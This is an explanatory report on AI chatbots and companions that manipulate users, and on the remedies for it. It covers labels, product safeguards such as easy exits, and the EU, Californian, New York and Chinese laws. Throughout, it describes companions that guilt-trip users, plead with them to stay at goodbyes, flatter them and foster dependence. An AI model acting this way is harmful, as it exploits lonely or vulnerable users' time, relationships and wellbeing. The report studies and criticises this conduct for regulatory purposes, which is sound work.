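Suppose nine chatbots out of ten move people 10 points towards the truth and the tenth moves them 10 points away from it. The average gain is (9 × 10 − 10)/10 = 8 points. A warning that halves the influence of every chatbot reduces the gain to 4 points. A warning does more good than harm only if most of the influence is bad or if the warning appears mainly where the influence is bad.

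Training people to recognise manipulative tactics gives them only partial protection. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 7,286 people in which such training helped them identify emotional manipulation. The training did not help them tell true claims from false ones unless the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

Flagging tactics as they appear is more selective in principle, but Smith and colleagues gave everyone a manipulative chatbot, so their experiment couldn't measure how often the flags would put people off honest advice. Disclosing a chatbot's instructions doesn't protect users if the company lies about them. If a companion learned from users' ratings to guilt-trip them, there may be no such instruction to disclose.

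Changing the model can be more selective. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell from about 12 points to 4.6. Its power to argue people out of them hardly changed, going from 13 points to 11.

### Safeguards in the product

Letting users leave easily is the best-supported of the common product safeguards. In De Freitas's experiments, manipulative replies to users' goodbyes kept people chatting after they had decided to leave. Banning such replies saves each user only a little time, but it has no downside for users.

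The trial by Kirk and colleagues indirectly supports making warm personas opt-in, because relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot made participants want it more. A cooler default would protect people who never change their settings. It would do less for those most drawn to warmth, who could still opt in. In another trial, more than half of the participants chose a flattering chatbot when they could. Companies should also let existing users keep the version they are used to.

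Opt-in memory would probably limit flattery more than dependence. Giving models a user's profile made them agree inappropriately more often, but memory made little difference to most outcomes in the month-long trial.

Reminders that a chatbot isn't human seem unhelpful for people who have deliberately chosen to talk to one. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and a colleague argue that these reminders could even worsen distress in people who are already isolated (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). Their paper is an opinion piece, not a trial, but the experiments on AI labels support its claim that such reminders do little.

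Break reminders are different because they tell users how long they have been talking, which people easily lose track of. The long trials of chatbot use did not test them. *AI Watchdog* cites brain-imaging research in which people were much less likely to ignore a warning if it didn't interrupt a task, so a reminder might work better at a pause than while the user is confiding something.

Age checks help only if the company also treats younger users differently. ChatGPT's stricter rules for under-18s protect a 15-year-old only if OpenAI recognises that he is under 18, and they don't protect a lonely adult.

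OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and parents who use them receive safety notifications about their teenager. The company reported "encouraging engagement from families" in February 2026, but the number of families using the controls doesn't show whether teenagers are better off. OpenAI could test this by offering a random half of families help with the set-up and later comparing the two groups of teenagers. Notifications could also make matters worse for teenagers whose problems are caused by a parent.

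OpenAI also said in February that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, whom it would notify if the user seemed to need support. This is a sound use of consent, because people can decide while they are well what should happen when they are unwell. It will do little for someone who has nobody to name. A false alarm would also reveal private troubles to a friend, so users should know beforehand what would trigger a message and what it would say.

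## Laws on manipulative AI and companions

Companies choose most of these safeguards themselves and can drop them when they become costly. By December 2026, the European Union, several US states and China had made some of them compulsory. The EU bans manipulation that is likely to do serious harm. The US states mostly regulate how companions respond to suicidal users and children, while China forbids companies from trying to make users dependent.

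### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans a few uses of AI. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques used on anyone, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of certain vulnerable groups. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets both. The Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

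A practice breaks Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
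4. The result causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission reads the word "purposefully" broadly enough to cover manipulation that nobody intended. A chatbot can break the ban if it learned manipulative techniques because people rated them highly, which is roughly what happened in the simulation by Williams and colleagues. Manipulation doesn't count if it is merely incidental and the company has taken proper precautions. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so an open guilt trip could qualify.

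The Commission borrows its test for distorted behaviour from consumer law. An authority asks whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average person in the targeted group, and doesn't have to prove that it actually impaired anyone's. If a chatbot tailors its messages to one user, the authority can consider the likely effect on that user instead.

Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Its severity, duration and cumulative effect matter, as do the number of people affected and how vulnerable they are. Damage to someone's reasoning is not enough by itself for the ban to apply. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. Users may feel stressed for a while, but the ban does not cover the chatbot because their health improves.

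Article 5(1)(b) replaces the condition about techniques with a requirement that the system exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty or membership of an ethnic minority. The harm must still be significant, but an authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired informed decision-making, because the Commission assumes that people in these groups are already less able to protect themselves.

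The ban does little about unequal effects that nobody planned. In the Commission's view, a system that treats poor people worse because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them. Rufus, the shopping assistant that misunderstood African American English, would almost certainly fall outside the ban. A company runs a greater risk of breaching the ban if it knows that its system discriminates unlawfully, can foresee significant harm and does nothing.

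### A companion that pleads with a lonely user

Suppose a lonely man of 40 says goodnight to his AI companion, and it begs him to stay, saying it will be alone until morning. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't protect him. The Commission says loneliness is not a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely, but that exploiting it may still break Article 5(1)(a).

The plea is probably a manipulative technique, but it is debatable whether it distorts the user's behaviour enough. Such replies kept people talking in De Freitas's experiments, but the Commission requires more than a minor influence. Even if the distortion is large enough, a single plea is almost certainly lawful, because losing a minute is not a significant harm.

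If the companion pleads every night for a year, and the man loses sleep, stops seeing friends and becomes depressed, the case is much stronger. One of the Commission's examples is a companion that could break the ban because it uses emotional cues to make people dependent and may drive some of them to suicidal behaviour. Another is a companion that doesn't break the ban, because its human-like design makes users more engaged but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Most real products fall between these two examples.

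The trial evidence would not help a regulator much here, because a company could respond that Kirk and colleagues found no measurable effect on depression or anxiety after a month.

Children would have better protection than adults. The Commission warns that simulated emotions can give children an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, and it considers some risks acceptable for adults but not for children. To protect a lonely man of 80 under Article 5(1)(b), an authority would have to show that the companion exploited a weakness due to his age, such as cognitive decline.

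The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, which favours companies in doubtful cases like this one.

### Disclosure, the Code of Practice and the Digital Omnibus

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI companions among the systems covered. Providers must give this notice by the user's first interaction, in terms a child can understand if children may use the system. They can omit it only if it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that the system is AI.

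This rule doesn't cover text autocompletion. It also doesn't cover messages that a person writes with AI help and personally sends, because the recipient isn't interacting with the AI directly. It therefore leaves out writing assistants, whose influence people seem especially bad at noticing. An AI facilitator that talks to a group would probably have to identify itself.

Disclosure labels did not make AI less persuasive in experiments, so the duty to disclose mainly protects people from mistaking a bot for a person. The Commission stresses that a system can meet the disclosure rules and still break Article 5 by manipulating people.

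The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for the makers of large models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most powerful models. The other three are cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code focuses on the strategic manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so, like Google DeepMind's threshold, it is poorly suited to AI companions.

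The Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It kept the manipulation ban and added bans on AI-made child sexual abuse material and on apps that undress people in photographs. It also gave companies more time to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that this delay doesn't apply to telling people they are talking to an AI.

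The Commission classes systems that recognise emotions as high-risk unless they are banned altogether. This category could include a companion that infers a user's mood from their voice. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the main duties for such high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight, have been postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### State laws and the federal inquiry in the United States

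The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a law on companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general chatbot like ChatGPT probably counts as a companion chatbot under the law.

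Operators must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could think it was human. They may not offer a companion at all without a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users in danger to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

- tell the user that the chatbot is AI
- remind the user at least every three hours to take a break
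- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

The law does not address dependence directly, and it would not stop a companion from pleading with a user to stay. An earlier version came closer to addressing dependence. According to the California Assembly's analysis, it included regular outside audits and a duty to take reasonable steps against giving users rewards at unpredictable times, the method that makes slot machines hard to leave. TechNet and other trade groups opposed the bill. According to a later California Legislature analysis, amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting and dropped the three-hour reminders for adults, and some supporters then withdrew their support.

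From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These counts will be hard to compare between apps because the reports will not include the number of users, and an app with more referrals may have a lower referral rate. Changes over time will also be hard to interpret, since a rise could mean that more users are in distress or that the company has become better at noticing distress.

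New York's companion law has been in force since November 2025. It also requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but it requires companions to remind adults as well as children that they aren't talking to a human. The reminders must come at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

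Washington state has gone further on manipulation with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies to take reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques aimed at minors, such as simulating loneliness or guilt when a child tries to end the conversation. This requirement does not cover adults.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into AI companions in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from engagement and how they enforce age limits. The FTC can compel them to answer, so the inquiry could expose internal test results that outside researchers never see. But the inquiry is a study and doesn't accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

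### China's rules on human-like AI

China's rules are the most direct attempt to regulate dependence. Five government agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The law firm City-Yuwa has translated the full text into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction to the public in mainland China. They exclude customer service, work assistants and education unless these involve continuing emotional interaction.

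Providers may not flatter users excessively in a way that induces dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. They may not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. They also may not design the service with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' minds or making them dependent. This last rule may be easy to evade, since a company can say that its goal was to attract daily users and that any dependence was accidental.

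In China, a provider that notices signs of dependence must remind the user, for example with a pop-up, that AI is producing the replies. Providers must also remind all users about the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user clearly threatens suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must require users to supply these contact details, whereas OpenAI planned to make a similar contact optional for adults.

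Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other human-like service. Providers must try to identify minors and switch them to a special mode, which lets parents limit spending and block particular characters.

The final rules require services to give older people clear risk warnings and to respond promptly when they ask for help. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes an earlier draft that would have barred services from simulating an older user's relatives. The final text has no such ban and encourages the use of the technology to provide companionship for the elderly. A widow can therefore still talk to a character based on her late husband, which may comfort her, but she might also find it harder than most users to stop.

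China also has a rule on goodbyes. When a user asks to leave, by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the user by prolonging the interaction. A plea to stay probably breaks this rule, whether or not the user is lonely or comes to any harm. It is unclear whether an ordinary "goodnight" counts as a request to leave.

The same rules prohibit content that conflicts with "core socialist values". A provider that monitors users for signs of dependence must therefore also police what its chatbot says about politics. A government that wanted only the monitoring for dependence would have to separate it from the political controls.

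### How the laws compare

| Law | What must be shown | Who is protected | Testing or reporting | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Manipulation or exploitation, distorted behaviour and likely significant harm | Everyone under (a); groups defined by age, disability or social and economic situation under (b) | No routine report under the ban itself; the Code covers the most powerful models | National authorities and, for some systems, the Commission's AI Office |
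| California | A missing notice, protocol or safeguard, plus an injury to the person suing | All users for suicide protocols; known minors for most other rules | Annual count of crisis referrals from July 2027 | Injured users, through the courts |
| New York | A missing notice or protocol | All users | No routine report | The attorney general |
| China | A forbidden practice or a missing safeguard | All users, with extra rules for minors and older people | Safety assessment at launch, after major changes and once a service is large | The internet regulator and other agencies |

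In China, a service counts as large once it has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover how long people use the service, their ages and how the provider handles emergencies. Providers submit it to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews the reports every year. This requirement comes closest to compulsory testing for dependence, although the rules do not require a trial or a comparison with non-users.

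The penalties differ even more. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the EU's maximum fine is €70 million. California lets an injured user claim $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater. China's fines under these rules are capped at 200,000 yuan, or just under $30,000, even when someone's life or health has been harmed. That is small for a large company, but Chinese regulators can also order it to stop the service, and app stores must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

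### Enforcement so far

Most of the known legal action against AI companions has used older laws. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million, partly because it had no effective age checks. The authority relied on privacy law, so it didn't have to prove that Replika had manipulated anyone. In the United States, the state lawsuits against OpenAI rely largely on consumer protection law.

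The newer laws have had little time to produce results. The European Commission's AI Office joined national authorities in enforcing the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). China's rules are less than five months old, and California's first annual reports are not due until next year.

### Whether anyone can prove the harm

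Critics of the EU's ban can fairly say that its threshold is too hard to meet. An authority has to link a manipulative technique to a person's decision, and that decision to a serious harm, when the person may already have been lonely or depressed. Evidence is also limited, because the company holds the chat logs and most of the experiments lasted weeks at most.

According to the Commission, harm need only be reasonably likely, so an authority can act before anyone is hurt. But showing that harm is reasonably likely still requires evidence about people, and little of that evidence concerns long-term users. A lower threshold could also cover ordinary advertising, or any companion that people enjoy.

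A rule about conduct avoids much of this difficulty. An inspector could repeat De Freitas's audit of farewell replies to check whether a companion obstructs users who want to leave. Such a rule covers only tactics that lawmakers have thought of, so a general ban is still useful as a backstop when companies invent new ones. For farewell pleas, though, the EU would do better with a specific rule like China's.

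### Adults, age checks and privacy

Several of these laws protect minors much better than adults. Lawmakers have reasons for this, since children are less experienced and adults are entitled to choose company that others think is bad for them. But a bereaved or depressed adult may be at greater risk than a contented 17-year-old. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), the legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin similarly argue that China's rules identify vulnerable groups by too simple a standard and should also take account of a person's mental state.

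Their proposal would require companies to learn more about their users' mental health. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that China's draft rules already required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence. To do this, a company must analyse intimate conversations, and it could use what it learns to keep users dependent. China's final rules limit that risk by requiring separate consent before a provider trains its models on sensitive personal data from chats. Companies don't need this information to follow rules that apply to all users, such as a ban on obstructing people who try to leave.

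Age checks raise the same problem. Suppose 10% of an app's users are minors, and software that estimates age catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 9,000 minors and 4,500 adults. A third of the people flagged would be adults, who might have to show identity documents to get their companion back. Some would rather leave than link their name to private conversations about sex or suicide.

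California avoids much of this by applying its rules for minors only when the operator knows a user's age. This protects privacy but gives companies a reason not to ask. A reasonable compromise would be an independent age-checking service that tells the app only whether someone is over 18 and then deletes the documents, though hackers would still target it.

### What restrictions could take away

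Some lonely people value their AI companions a great deal, and a badly designed rule could hurt them. Under China's rules, a 16-year-old who confides in a virtual boyfriend loses access to it, and the grief of Replika users after the 2023 update suggests that this could be painful. China requires providers to give notice, where possible, before they end a service, but users still lose the relationship.

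This objection is strongest against bans on whole types of companion. Even there, the trials found short-term relief from loneliness more reliably than lasting benefit, and lawmakers may reasonably be more cautious with children. The objection is much weaker against rules on exits, crisis protocols or deception, which leave the companion available. For example, people who value talking to a companion every evening can still do so under a rule that stops it from pressuring them to stay.
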